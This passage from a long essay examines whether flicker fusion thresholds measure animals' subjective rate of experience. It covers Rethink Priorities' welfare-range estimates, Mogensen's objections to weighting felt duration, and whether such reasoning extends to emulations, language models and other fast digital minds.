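The answer also depends on whose felt second serves as the unit. The calculation above fixes the human's rate at 1 and treats the bird's as uncertain. If we instead fix the bird's rate at 1, there is a 0.39 chance that the human's rate is 60/146, or 0.41, and a 0.61 chance that it is 1, for an average of 0.77. The bird's pain then counts 1/0.77, or about 1.3, times as much as the human's. The same beliefs therefore give 1.6 or 1.3 depending on which rate we fix, and no flicker measurement can show which one we should fix.

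Schukraft says it would be unwise to put CFF values directly into cost-effectiveness estimates. His 39 percent probability covers any rough correlation, even one in which doubling the threshold adds only a tenth to felt time. The chance that felt time rises in proportion to CFF must be smaller, so the flycatcher example is probably an exaggeration. He also advises more caution the more two animals differ in body, ancestry and way of life, and a bird and a primate differ greatly in all three.

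About two-thirds of the species in Schukraft's survey have lower thresholds than humans, so a simple multiplier would make a minute of pain count for less in most of the animals studied than in humans. But Schukraft doesn't treat low thresholds as evidence of slow experience in animals that are nocturnal or rely little on sight. This caveat applies to most geckos, which are active at night. Geckos have a threshold of about 20 Hz and iguanas about 80 Hz, so the multiplier would treat an iguana's pain as lasting four times as long in experience as a gecko's.

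Following this advice by ignoring the low thresholds and keeping the high ones would introduce its own bias, because the adjustments could then only raise an animal's weight relative to a human's. Schukraft prefers to collect several independent measures, including the temporal resolution of other senses, and to trust a conclusion more when most of them agree. Single thresholds are also less precise than they look. One study he cites gives 87 ± 9 Hz for domestic chickens, a range of 1.3 to 1.6 times the usual human figure.

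### Felt time in welfare-range research

Rethink Priorities later did use flicker thresholds, but discounted them for uncertainty. Its *Welfare Range Estimates* covers eleven farmed species, from pigs to silkworms, and aims to help charities and funders compare work on animals with work on people. Because there is no agreed measure of how intense an animal's feelings are, the researchers surveyed more than a hundred traits that might indicate a capacity for intense pleasure or pain, such as complex decision-making and a rich emotional life.

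Duffy's *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* describes the calculation. A program runs 10,000 simulations of which traits each species has, and various models turn the traits into a score. The program divides this score by the human score, assuming that humans have every trait. It then adjusts the result using the ratio of the animal's CFF to the human CFF, and multiplies it by the probability that the animal is sentient, meaning that it has experiences that feel good or bad.

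The flicker adjustment assumes a 28 percent chance that CFF matters for an animal's welfare range. That equals 0.7 × 0.4, the two rounded probabilities that Rethink Priorities quotes from Schukraft: about 70 percent that rates of experience differ in ways that matter morally, and about 40 percent that CFF roughly tracks them. But Schukraft's 40 percent already factors in the 70 percent. If the 28 percent came from multiplying the two, it counts the same doubt twice and should have been about 39 percent.

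The table shows how much difference this could make. The multipliers are illustrative and use the same simple average as the flycatcher example, a human threshold of 60 Hz, and animal thresholds from Schukraft's essay or from Inger and colleagues. The last two columns give the published estimates, on a scale where a human's welfare range is 1. These estimates already include Rethink Priorities' own flicker adjustment and its discount for the chance that the animal isn't sentient.

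| Animal | CFF (Hz) | Multiplier at 28% | Multiplier at 39% | Median published estimate | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 87 | 1.13 | 1.18 | 0.332 | 0.002–0.869 |
| Octopus | 72 | 1.06 | 1.08 | 0.213 | 0.004–1.471 |
| Honeybee | 200 | 1.65 | 1.91 | 0.071 | 0–0.461 |
| Salmon | 72 | 1.06 | 1.08 | 0.056 | 0–0.513 |
| Crayfish | 53 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.038 | 0–0.491 |

Except for bees, the flicker adjustment is small compared with everything else in dispute. The top of the chicken's range is more than 400 times the bottom, while using 39 percent instead of 28 changes the chicken's multiplier by about 5 percent. The bee's multiplier is larger, but it does little to narrow the gap between the bee's median and the pig's median of 0.515.

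The adjustment also may not belong in a welfare range at all. Rethink Priorities says its estimates concern the peak intensity of feelings at a given time, not over time, whereas CFF is supposed to be evidence about duration, or how much felt time passes. With the adjustment included, the published numbers make more sense as estimates of how much welfare an animal can have per second of clock time than as estimates of intensity alone. Anyone who uses them should multiply by clock time, because multiplying by felt time would apply the adjustment twice.

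An example that Rethink Priorities gives for chickens shows where the rate would enter if researchers kept it separate. Suppose that a chicken's welfare range is 10 percent of a human's. Suppose also that over a year a conventional cage leaves the average hen half as badly off as she could possibly be, and a cage-free system leaves her a quarter as badly off. The reform then improves her welfare by a quarter of the negative half of her range. If good and bad feelings have the same maximum strength, the gain per hen per year is

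0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025 DALYs.

A DALY, or disability-adjusted life year, is health economists' unit for the loss of one year of healthy human life. If the 10 percent describes intensity alone and a hen has 1.45 times as much felt time as a person (87/60), the gain per hen rises from 0.025 to 0.036 DALYs. With the expected multiplier of 1.18 from the table, it is about 0.029. For a campaign that reaches a million hens, the three figures come to 25,000, 36,000 and 29,000 DALYs. A funder choosing between that campaign and a human health programme might care about the difference, but an error in the 10 percent figure could easily matter more.

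Rethink Priorities' work became an Oxford University Press book, *Weighing Animal Welfare* (2024). Fischer, who edited the book, says in *New Open Access Book* that the basic method has not changed, and describes the estimates as showing how intense an animal's feelings can be relative to a human's. His main conclusion is that many farmed animals can probably have pains not much less intense than the worst human ones. That conclusion doesn't depend on felt time, so if hens also had more felt time than people, their pain would matter more for a separate reason.

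*Songbirds & Honeybees*, a summary of Schukraft's work by Faunalytics, which supplies research to animal charities, says that ranking animals by felt time would make honeybees look most in need of attention, instead of great apes. Faunalytics presents this change in priorities as conditional, and suggests that unconvinced readers treat felt time as a reminder of how differently animals may live. A ranking based on felt time alone also leaves out whether bees have feelings and how intense those feelings are.

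### Whether felt duration matters in itself

Every multiplier so far assumes premise 5, that feeling longer in itself makes a pain worse. Mogensen argues against this premise. To isolate felt duration, he compares pains that have the same intensity and clock duration and are alike in every other way that matters, and asks whether faster thinking or more frames could make one of them worse.

On the cognitivist view, a minute feels longer when a person's thoughts run faster relative to outside events. Suppose two people burn their hands and feel equally intense pain for one minute, but one of them thinks four times as fast as usual. To Mogensen, the speed of someone's thoughts seems irrelevant to how bad her pain is. He sees no reason to care about it except that a theory has identified it with felt duration. He thinks the same argument works against Prosser's theory, on which felt duration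 depends on the actions a person sees as open to her.

People feel more pain when they attend to it, expect it to increase or imagine disaster, and someone whose mind is racing may do all of these. Mogensen accepts this, but he thinks such thoughts mainly make the pain more intense. On that view, researchers should record the effect under intensity. If a fast-thinking animal dwelt on its injuries less than a person does, thinking quickly might even reduce its suffering.

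The argument relies on a judgment about a theoretical description, and such judgments can be wrong. Describing pain as nerve cells firing also leaves most people unmoved, but pain matters a great deal. Perhaps "faster thoughts" sounds unimportant for the same reason, but is what makes a long pain bad. Mogensen replies that philosophers disagree about whether pain is just brain activity. The cognitivist view, by contrast, describes felt duration in terms drawn from people's own experience, such as thoughts and perceived events. He thinks that if this were the right account of something important, people should be able to recognise the importance.

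That reply is reasonable, but it won't persuade everyone. Someone who thinks four times as fast during a minute of agony has four times as many chances to wish it would stop. Some people will feel that this makes the minute worse even if the pain is no more intense. Others will say that each wish lasts only a quarter as long, so the total amount of wishing is the same. They then disagree about whether to measure a mental life by the number of events in it or by clock time, which is close to the question they started with.

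### Counting frames

The frame view seems to offer a better reason to care about felt duration. If experience comes in discrete units, a long pain consists of many units of pain, so an animal with more units per second would seem to have more pain per second, and this appears to need no further explanation.

Mogensen's objection concerns minds whose experience is continuous. He sees nothing in the nature of consciousness that requires experience to come in frames, even if human and animal experience does. A continuous mind could be in pain for a minute, and someone who measures pain by counting experiences has to decide how many experiences that minute contains. There seem to be three possible answers.

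- There is no such number. The count then gives no way to say how much pain the continuous mind has, or to compare it with the pain of a mind that has frames.
- There are uncountably many, one for each instant. A continuous mind's briefest twinge would then contain more experiences than a lifetime of agony in a mind with frames. Its one-second pain and its eight-hour pain would also contain the same infinite number.
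- There is exactly one for each unbroken stretch of consciousness. A continuous mind that woke up, suffered for eight hours and passed out would then be no worse off than one that suffered for a second.

None of these is believable, so Mogensen concludes that the number of frames can't be the basic measure of how much pain there is. If dividing a pain into more frames makes it worse, something must explain why.

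The argument is strong against using a single measure for every possible mind, but weaker against counting frames only when comparing animals that all have them. If every animal with feelings has discrete experience, a welfare researcher might never need to compare minds whose experience is continuous. But this narrower proposal still lacks a reason to think that frames matter, and it fails if White is right that the evidence for frames in humans is unpersuasive.

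#### Peaks of pain

Mogensen suggests two explanations of why more frames might make a pain worse. One is that an animal with finer temporal resolution, and so shorter frames, may feel brief peaks of pain that longer frames would average out. These peaks would make the pain worse overall if badness rises faster than intensity, as some philosophers believe, so that a pain of intensity 8 is more than twice as bad as one of intensity 4.

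Suppose that badness per second is the square of intensity, and that a pain switches rapidly between intensities of 8 and 2, with equal time at each. An animal with short frames feels every switch, so the average badness per second is (64 + 4)/2 = 34. An animal whose frames are long enough to average over the switches feels a steady 5, so its badness per second is 25. The first animal's pain is 36 percent worse, although both pains have the same clock duration and average intensity.

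This works only for pains that vary within a frame. A steady ache of intensity 5 has a badness of 25 per second for both animals, however many frames they have. Even the 450-millisecond windows from the offset experiments would preserve much of the rise and fall of a pain that throbs about once a second. Mogensen also describes the averaging as pure conjecture. If a long frame instead registered the highest intensity within it, the animal with long frames would feel a constant 8, which has a badness of 64 per second, and would be the worse off of the two.

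A flycatcher's CFF helps little in deciding the matter because it measures how well the bird's eyes separate flashes, while this explanation depends on how well the bird separates changes in pain.

#### Gaps in experience

On the other explanation, consciousness switches on and off without our noticing, so each moment of pain would be a short burst followed by a gap of unconsciousness. If an animal had more frames per second and each burst were still the same length, the gaps would be shorter and the animal would be in pain for more of each second.

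Let each burst last *x* milliseconds and each gap *y* milliseconds. Pain then fills *x*/(*x* + *y*) of the time. Once the bursts come so fast that the gaps disappear, pain fills all of it and can't fill any more. The greatest possible increase is therefore

(*x* + *y*)/*x* = 1 + *y*/*x*.

If each frame is a 50-millisecond burst of pain followed by a 50-millisecond gap, there are ten frames and half a second of pain in each second. Fifteen frames a second, with bursts of the same length, would raise this to 0.75 seconds and make the pain 1.5 times as bad. At twenty frames a second, the gaps are gone and the pain reaches its maximum of twice as bad. If a flycatcher had 24 frames a second, its bursts would have to be shorter than 50 milliseconds, and its pain would still be only twice as bad, not 2.4 times. With bursts of 90 milliseconds and gaps of 10, faster frames could make the pain at most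 11 percent worse.

Nobody knows the values of *x* and *y*, or whether there are gaps. Herzog and colleagues write about gaps between conscious percepts, but Mogensen argues that their experiments show only that the content of experience changes in steps. A liquid crystal screen also changes in steps, but it holds each picture until the next one replaces it. If experience works like that, there are no gaps, so *y* is zero and faster frames add nothing. Mogensen grants that gaps are possible, since an experience could have gaps even if what is experienced seems uninterrupted.

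The explanation also works only if bursts stay roughly the same length as they become more frequent. If an animal has twice as many bursts and each lasts half as long, it spends the same share of clock time in pain as before. Mogensen knows of no reason to expect a constant length even within one person, and there is still less reason to expect it across species.

Even if all of this were true, it would not make felt duration important. The fast animal would be worse off because it was conscious and in pain for more clock time. Clock time would still be the right measure, but people would have been wrong about how much of a painful minute an animal actually spends feeling pain.

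A reader of Mogensen's summary, *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, raised a difficulty for this conclusion. If the bursts are instantaneous, with gaps between them, their total clock duration is zero however many there are, so measuring pain by clock time would imply that the animal has none. It seems more sensible to count the bursts, so that twice as many would mean twice as much pain. The formula supports this, because 1 + *y*/*x* grows without limit as *x* approaches zero.

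Mogensen replied that the objection was interesting and he needed to think more about it. He suggested that the problem may come from a general oddity of things that have zero measure but are not nothing, such as possible events with probability zero. Instantaneous experiences may not exist, since brain processes take time. But if they did, the frame view would have a good answer to Mogensen's challenge, at least for minds that had them.

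### The subject's own perspective

The main reason to think that felt duration matters is that pain is bad because of how it feels. Many philosophers hold that how well a life goes depends on the perspective of the individual living it. Clock time is not part of that perspective. If an hour of pain feels like three hours to an animal, it seems natural to count it as three. Mogensen accepts that this is the intuitive view, but presents his argument as a reason to give it up.

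Schukraft supports the view that subjective duration matters by comparing duration with intensity. If two animals receive the same electric shock and one feels more pain, we count the pain and not the voltage, and he sees no reason to treat duration differently. In his summary, Mogensen answers that the comparison supports clock time. When someone touches a hot stove, the heat of the stove is different from the intensity of her pain, and only the intensity of the pain matters in itself. Likewise, the time her hand spends on the stove is different from the time the burning sensation lasts, and only the second matters in itself. But a clock can measure how long the sensation lasts. Asking how long it also seems to last would be like asking how intense a pain seems, as opposed to how intense it is, and Mogensen doubts that this question makes sense.

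The reply shows that Schukraft's analogy doesn't establish his conclusion. A defender of felt duration can still argue that a pain's intensity is entirely a matter of how it feels, while its clock duration is not a matter of feeling in the same way, since a clock can surprise people. If only what is felt can make a pain worse, then the counterpart of intensity is felt duration, not clock duration. Mogensen challenges this defender to say what this feeling of duration consists in and why it matters.

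Felt duration could also explain why some philosophers think that an episode of intense happiness can't make up for an equally intense episode of suffering that lasts just as long. Mogensen notes that people tend to feel time pass slowly when they are in pain and quickly when they are enjoying themselves. Suppose an hour of suffering feels like 90 minutes and an hour of happiness feels like 45. If felt time is the right measure, there is twice as much suffering as happiness, and we could explain the belief without assuming that pain counts for more.

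This is modest support at best. Someone could reject the belief, or explain it by saying that the worst pains are more intense than the best pleasures. If the explanation based on experienced speed is right, it also creates a problem for giving each species a single multiplier. A hen might have a higher *s* when injured than when dust-bathing. Her maximum CFF would be the same in both cases, so it couldn't show how much longer her bad hours felt than her good ones.

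Many people find more support for felt duration when they imagine one simulated life run at several speeds, and Mogensen responds to that case separately. He thinks the arguments together should greatly reduce confidence in any adjustment for felt time. Schukraft gave a 70 percent chance that species differ in their rates of experience in ways that matter morally. Mogensen gives 10 to 30 percent, though he says his view is not very stable. His lower estimate reflects greater doubt that the differences matter, rather than greater doubt that they exist.

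Replacing Schukraft's 71 percent with 10 to 30 percent, while keeping the 55 percent chance that CFF tracks the difference, lowers the chance that the full ratio applies from 39 percent to between 5.5 and 16.5 percent. The flycatcher's expected multiplier then drops from about 1.6 to between 1.08 and 1.24. The leatherback turtle, which has a threshold of 15 Hz, sees its multiplier rise from 0.71 to between 0.88 and 0.96. Mogensen likewise concludes that small, fast animals should get less weight than Schukraft's figures suggest, and large, slow ones more.

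A high rate of experience might still matter indirectly. Whatever makes an animal's mind fast might also make its pains more intense, or change how long they last by the clock. Mogensen doesn't think there is currently good evidence for either effect, but he regards the question as open. Answering it would require measuring pain itself in species with fast and slow rates of experience.

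## Whether the inference extends to fast artificial minds

The dispute over the pied flycatcher concerns a factor of about two. Writers on artificial minds discuss factors of thousands or millions, so felt time could matter far more there, if it matters at all. The two topics are sometimes discussed together, as when *Do Smaller Animals Have Faster Subjective Experiences?* quotes a passage in which a computer mind watches a coffee mug fall in extreme slow motion. But a flicker threshold provides little evidence about how fast a machine's mind would run, and the main argument for felt time in fast computers doesn't use one.

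### Claims about digital speed

The coffee mug example comes from *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Bostrom and the AI researcher Yudkowsky. They describe an emulation, which is a computer simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to reproduce its processing. To make one, researchers might preserve a brain, slice it thinly and scan the slices under microscopes. They would then map the neurons and their connections and simulate the network on a computer, using models of how each type of neuron and connection behaves.

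A faster computer would run the same emulation faster. Suppose that an emulation is conscious, runs at 1,000 times the speed of the original brain and watches the world through a video camera. If someone dropped a mug, the emulation could finish the morning newspaper and send a few emails before the mug landed, because each clock second would give it 1,000 seconds of subjective time, or about 17 minutes.

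For Bostrom and Yudkowsky, the rate of subjective experience depends on the speed of the underlying processing, and they distinguish it from a distorted sense of time. A stimulant such as cocaine may make thoughts race, but they doubt that it speeds up the brain's basic computations much. They think it more likely that the brain switches between more thoughts and spends less subjective time on each. A cognitivist about felt duration, who judges it by the speed of thought, might say that the drug user really has more felt time.

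Bostrom and Yudkowsky also ask whether an emulation sentenced to four years in prison should serve them in clock time or subjective time. At 1,000 times human speed, four years by the clock would be 4,000 subjective years, while four subjective years would take about a day and a half. Their Principle of Subjective Rate of Time states that where an experience's duration matters in itself, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts". They say explicitly that they are not arguing for this principle.

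*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) uses the idea that faster minds experience more subjective time to argue that some digital minds could gain far more well-being than people from the same resources. Because computer clock speeds are millions of times higher than the firing rates of neurons, Shulman and Bostrom infer that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than people, and perhaps millions. If a mind fits thousands of subjective years into a calendar year, they think its gain from living longer should be measured in subjective time. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively proposes that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation.

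In *The Age of Em*, the economist Hanson (2016) forecasts a society of emulations, or "ems". He expects a typical em to be a "kilo-em", which runs at 1,000 times human speed. The cost of running an em would rise in proportion to its speed, probably from a millionth of human speed up to a million times human speed. Ems could buy speed, and they could change their speed by moving to different hardware.

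Bostrom and Yudkowsky note that the fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times a second and that the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres per second, half a millionth of the speed of light. They conclude that a brain a million times faster than ours, which would live through a subjective year every 31 seconds, seems physically possible. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so this speed is an estimate of what hardware might allow.

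A fast processor does not guarantee a fast emulation, however. Suppose a processor completes a billion steps a second and needs 10,000 sequential steps to simulate a millisecond of brain activity. It simulates 100 seconds of brain activity each second, so the emulation runs only 100 times as fast as a brain, even though the processor's clock ticks a million times as fast as the fastest neurons fire.

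### Fast cameras and fast minds

A camera needs at least two frames per cycle to record a flickering light correctly, one for the light phase and one for the dark, so a camera that takes 60 frames a second can record flicker only up to 30 Hz. Suppose that a filter removes any faster flicker, which could otherwise appear in the frames as a false, slower flicker.

If a kilo-em, an emulated mind running at 1,000 times human speed, sees through a camera that records 60 frames per second, its flicker fusion threshold is at most 30 Hz, half the usual human figure. But if its felt time rises with its processing speed, each frame lasts about 17 felt seconds, and a light flickering at 30 Hz would appear to be on for 17 seconds and then off for 17 seconds. A researcher who took felt time to be proportional to the threshold would conclude that the kilo-em has half as much felt time as a person. On Bostrom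 and Yudkowsky's assumptions it has 1,000 times as much, so the researcher's estimate would be too low by a factor of 2,000.

A camera with 2,000 frames a second would raise the limit to 1,000 Hz without changing the emulation's mind. If the simulation also includes the person's eyes, and the emulation looks at a virtual lamp in a simulated room, the eyes run 1,000 times faster than normal too, so the threshold rises from 60 Hz to 60,000 Hz by the clock. Here CFF would track processing speed exactly, because everything in the person speeds up together, as in von Baer's month-long human life. This is the one case in which the threshold gives the right ratio, and it does so only because the person who set up the simulation already knew the ratio.

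An event camera can follow flicker far beyond the limit of any insect because each of its pixels signals changes in brightness with microsecond accuracy, but it has no thoughts or experiences. The camera could be connected to an emulation running at a thousandth of human speed, with a small program that lit a warning sign whenever the camera detected flicker. The emulation would then detect flicker at thousands of hertz, although it would experience only a thousandth of a second in each clock second.

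The table assumes, for the sake of argument, that emulations are conscious and that their felt time is proportional to their processing speed.

| Observer | Fastest flicker it can detect | Felt seconds per clock second |
|---|---|---|
| Person | about 60 Hz | 1 |
| Kilo-em with a 60-frame camera | 30 Hz | 1,000 |
| Kilo-em with a 2,000-frame camera | 1,000 Hz | 1,000 |
| Kilo-em with simulated eyes and a virtual lamp | about 60,000 Hz | 1,000 |
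| Emulation at a thousandth of human speed, with an event camera | thousands of Hz | 0.001 |
| Event camera alone | thousands of Hz | none |

Machines have several speeds that people might confuse with CFF. The closest is the sensor rate, which is how quickly a camera or microphone registers changes. Like the retinal response measured by an electroretinogram, it limits what the rest of the system can detect. But the sensor is the easiest part to replace, so its rate is the weakest evidence about the mind that uses it.

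A processor's clock speed, the number of basic steps it completes each second, does not determine how quickly anything like a thought occurs, as the emulation of 10,000 steps per millisecond shows. Output rate, such as words per second, depends partly on how much processing goes into each word. A program that produces words twice as fast might do half as much processing for each one.

Reaction time also depends on distance. No signal travels faster than light, so an emulation controlling a robot 15,000 km away must wait at least a tenth of a second for a signal from the robot to arrive and its command to return. A person standing beside the robot could react almost as quickly. For a kilo-em, which runs at a thousand times human speed, that delay lasts 100 felt seconds. Hanson calculates that kilo-ems would need to be within 15 km of one another to meet comfortably in virtual reality, because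 longer signal delays would exceed their reaction times.

None of these speeds is a CFF in the full sense, because a CFF is a property of a whole observer, from the sensor to the response. An engineer could measure a robot's CFF by training it as Boström and colleagues trained their birds. The result would show which part of the robot lost the signal first, and that part might have nothing to do with any experience the robot had.

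Some theories of consciousness would use a different speed. Integrated information theory measures consciousness by how strongly the parts of a physical system affect one another as a whole. According to *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026), the theory sets a system's unit of subjective time at whichever value makes its rate of information integration highest. This unit depends on the physical circuits, so it need not match the speed of the brain they simulate. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) explains that some supporters of the theory also deny that ordinary digital computers can be conscious. If they are right, running such a computer faster would add no felt time, because the computer would have no experience.

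### Language models and interrupted time

An emulation at least works the way a brain does, but language models, the programs behind chatbots, work quite differently. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Shanahan (2025) points out in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* that a separate computation produces each token and that the operator can pause for any length of time between tokens. The pause does not affect the text that follows.

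An animal's speed of perception matters to its survival. If a mouse's brain paused while the mouse was running from a cat, the cat would catch it. Biologists can therefore reason about why evolution favoured that speed. By contrast, a chatbot's speed matters mostly to the person waiting for an answer.

A text-only model also doesn't receive a continuous stream of input that could flicker. Shanahan contrasts its input with an animal's, which is usually stable enough from moment to moment that the animal notices a change such as a flash. A model receives a sequence of tokens, each unlike the one before, and he suggests that any consciousness it had would have no place for change as humans experience it. His discussion covers chatbots of the kind available in early 2024, not systems that take in images or use tools. A system connected to live video would have a sensor rate, but the sensor would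 still reveal little about its mind.

Someone could give a text-only model a kind of flicker test by measuring a lamp's brightness a million times a second and pasting the readings into a conversation. If the readings alternated between "light" and "dark", the model could report that the lamp was flickering hundreds of thousands of times a second. But this would be the light meter's threshold, since the model would give the same answer if the readings had taken a year to collect.

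*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) distinguishes two timelines for a language model, one measured in tokens and the other in clock time. They can diverge widely, since a user can add many tokens in a moment by pasting in a long passage and adds none while away at lunch. A model takes in no new outside input while generating text, but if it had information about its own speed, it could in principle estimate how long it had been writing from the number of tokens it had produced. That would be a judged duration, and it could be accurate without any felt time.

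Suppose some such model has experiences. Shanahan resists the conclusion that its separate computations would give it only isolated instants, because each computation draws on the earlier conversation and predicts what comes next. He also considers that people might one day describe such systems as conscious and still find that words about the flow of time don't apply to them. In that case, there would be no hidden fact about their rate of experience for a better test to discover.

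*On the Flicker* (2026), an online essay, describes another possibility, which it attributes to the philosopher Jonathan Birch. An AI might have a brief flicker of experience each time it generates a response, with nothing connecting one flicker to the next. This idea is unrelated to flicker fusion. If it were true, the number of flickers in an hour would depend largely on how many questions people asked, and faster hardware would not necessarily make a flicker feel longer.

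### The premises in engineered systems

The evolutionary argument for premise 3 is that fast vision uses resources that would be wasted on a slow mind. This argument does not apply directly to machines, because an engineer can attach a fast camera to a slow computer and often has good reason to. For example, high-speed cameras record bullets in flight so that people can study the pictures later at their own pace.

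Economic competition might restore part of the link between sensor speed and mental speed. Hanson thinks a faster em would suit a smaller body, so a kilo-em might control one about a millimetre tall. Such a body would move and topple too quickly for a mind at human speed to control, and anyone who paid for the fast mind would probably pay for fast sensors too. But he expects most ems to work in virtual offices, where they would need no camera. Ems with identical minds could also choose different sensors for different jobs.

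The speeds claimed for digital minds are also far beyond those estimated for animals. The highest insect thresholds that Mogensen and Haarlem cite are roughly four to six times the usual human figure. In a summary for Rethink Priorities, Schukraft estimates from 13 measures that animals' rates of experience span at most two orders of magnitude, with humans about in the middle, which puts the fastest animals at around ten times the human rate. Claims about digital minds start at thousands of times the human rate, and Mogensen notes that electronic circuits can change state billions of times faster than neurons react. Even a perfect correlation between CFF and felt time in animals would be a poor basis for extrapolating that far.

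Differences between species also have causes other than speed. A flycatcher's photoreceptors, brain and way of life all differ from a person's, whereas an emulation is supposed to differ from the person it copies only in speed and in what it is made of. Adding more birds and insects to the sample would therefore not show whether speed alone increases felt time.

On premise 4, though, an emulation is an easier case than a flycatcher. The lack of a common unit of thought stops being a problem when one mind is a faster version of the other. If the emulation lives in a virtual world that speeds up with it, each clock second contains 1,000 times as many thoughts, perceived opportunities to act and (if experience has frames) frames as it does for the original person. Each theory gives the same ratio, so it matters less which is right.

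Lee's doubts would remain, because if a wait has no total felt length, a faster mind can't have more of it. The advantage also applies only to emulations and similar minds. A language model differs from a person far more than a bird does, and it has no slower biological version to compare it with.

### One life at several speeds

The strongest support for felt time in digital minds comes from a thought experiment that needs no animal data. Mogensen imagines a woman, Simone, whose nervous system has contained tiny probes since birth. The probes record all her neural activity down to the molecular level. After her death, people use the recordings to simulate her whole life on a computer. Suppose the simulation is conscious and has the same experiences Simone did.

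They then run it several more times at different clock speeds. One run takes decades and another less than an hour, but the computer performs the same computations each time. Every run contains the same childhood, toothaches and summer holidays, and every copy of Simone would describe them in the same words. Many people think the lives must be equally good, at least as far as their experiences go. If they are, clock time can't be what matters, because it differs enormously between the runs. The obvious alternative is felt time, which is the same in all of them.

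Mogensen accepts that felt time would be a plausible explanation if the lives were equally good. But he denies that we have good reason to think so, and he answers two arguments that they are equally good.

#### Matching the moments

According to the first argument, the lives are equally good because Simone couldn't tell them apart. But someone could be in pain for one minute while having false memories of five earlier minutes of pain. At the end, she couldn't tell her experience from a real six-minute pain, yet the six-minute pain is worse. Two experiences are indistinguishable only if they match throughout, and checking this requires deciding which moment of one to compare with which moment of the other.

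One way to compare the runs is to start a clock at the beginning of each and match moments with the same reading. After half an hour, Simone might be middle-aged in the fastest run and a newborn in the slowest, and the two Simones could easily tell their experiences apart. Another way is to match moments at the same stage of life, such as the same birthday, which makes the runs indistinguishable. But Mogensen points out that the first method assumes that clock time is what matters, and the second assumes that felt time is.

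A defender might avoid choosing by calling two experiences indistinguishable if there is any one-to-one matching under which the subject can't tell the matched moments apart. Mogensen rejects this with a simpler example. A mind with almost no memory feels a constant pain for one second and then ceases to exist. In a second case, the same mind feels the same constant pain for two seconds. Match each time *t* in the first pain with

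*f*(*t*) = 2*t*

in the second. The moment at 0.25 seconds goes with the one at 0.5, the moment at 0.5 with the one at 1, and the end of the first pain with the end of the second. Every moment of either pain has a partner, and no pair differs in any way that the mind could detect. By this definition the pains are indistinguishable, yet the second is surely worse, because it is the same at every instant and lasts twice as long. So indistinguishable experiences can differ in how bad they are.

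One reader of *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights* compared Mogensen's definition to the mistake of concluding that the range from 0 to 1 is as long as the range from 0 to 2 because their numbers can be matched one-to-one. Mogensen replied that his definition also requires the subject to be unable to tell the matched moments apart.

Defenders of felt time can accept the example without giving up their view. The mind runs at the same speed in both cases, so the two-second pain also has twice the felt duration, even though the mind can't remember the first second during the next. Mogensen himself suggests, in an earlier version of the paper, that the felt duration of a long experience could be the sum of the felt durations of its parts. The example therefore defeats one argument for treating Simone's lives as equally good, but it doesn't settle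 whether they are.

Defenders could also require each step of the computation in one run to match the same step in the other. Simone's runs meet this condition. If the mind in pain goes through 1,000 steps a second, its two pains don't, because one has 1,000 steps and the other 2,000. The stricter rule therefore gives defenders the results they want in both cases. But someone who measures pain by the clock has no reason to accept that the steps should match, so the rule is more a statement of the defenders' view than an argument for it.

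#### Computation without time

The second argument is that the lives must be equally good because the same computation produces them. A Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, follows fixed rules to get from one configuration of symbols to the next. The model specifies the order of the configurations, but not how long each one lasts or how long the machine takes to move between them. If a mind is a computation of this kind, it seems the hardware's speed can't affect the mind.

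Mogensen replies that the absence of time is a well-known limitation of the model. Critics of computational theories of mind, such as van Gelder and Port, use it as an objection, because real thinking happens in real time. Defenders answer that researchers can add assumptions about how long the brain takes to perform each operation. Neither side treats the omission as a discovery about minds. Similarly, the lack of a tempo marking in a musical score doesn't mean that slow and fast performances last equally long.

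A defender can reply that the comparison with music assumes what is in dispute. If consciousness depends only on the computation, then elapsed time can't affect it, because elapsed time isn't part of the computation. One commenter on Mogensen's summary defended the argument by suggesting that a digital mind's experience might be a sum of discrete states, with no continuous flow. Mogensen answered that discrete experiences can still take up time. He added that the argument about Simone assumes this, because it starts from runs of different lengths.

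The stricter kind of computationalism also has difficulties with time. Campero and colleagues quote a question from Shiller about a computation paused mid-experience and restarted 1,000 years later. Does the experience last 1,000 years, or does the subject feel nothing during the pause? They also describe a richer idea of computation, developed for real-time computing, in which correct timing is part of the task. Someone who accepted this idea could hold both that minds are computations and that Simone's fastest and slowest runs differ in a way that matters.

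But the paused computation is also a problem for measuring experience by clock time. If Simone is in pain when the pause begins and her experience continues unchanged, she undergoes 1,000 years of pain that she could never notice or remember. Most people would say that she feels nothing while the machine is idle. Another commenter observed that lowering a processor's clock speed only lengthens the wait before the next step, without slowing the signals inside the processor. If those short waits are also free of experience, a slow run has the same amount of experience as a fast one, with longer gaps.

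Suppose a simulation takes 10¹⁸ steps and signals move for a tenth of a nanosecond in each step.

| Clock speed | Length of the run | Time during which signals are moving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GHz | 31.7 years | 3.2 years |
| 5 GHz | 6.3 years | 3.2 years |

If Simone has experiences only while signals are moving, both lives contain 3.2 years of experience by the clock. Someone who measures welfare in clock time would then agree that the lives are equally good, without appealing to felt time. Mogensen acknowledges in a footnote that someone who accepts gaps in experience might deny that the runs contain different amounts of experience in clock time.

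The two measures agree for runs on the same kind of chip. But a faster chip would also shorten the time during which signals move, and Simone's original brain had no processor clock with waits to lengthen. Experience might also continue between steps, as a liquid crystal screen holds its picture between refreshes. In those cases the two measures still conflict.

The conflict is sharpest when the same hardware can run a life many times. Suppose a computer can simulate an 80-year life in one year, with no gaps in experience. In 80 years it can run the life once slowly or 80 times in a row. Measured by clock time, both choices contain the same amount of pleasure and pain. Many people will find it hard to believe that 80 complete lives contain no more happiness than one. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two runs of a program contain twice as much experience as one, and that running a computation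 in half the time leaves its experience unchanged. On those assumptions, the 80 fast lives contain 80 times as much experience as the slow one.

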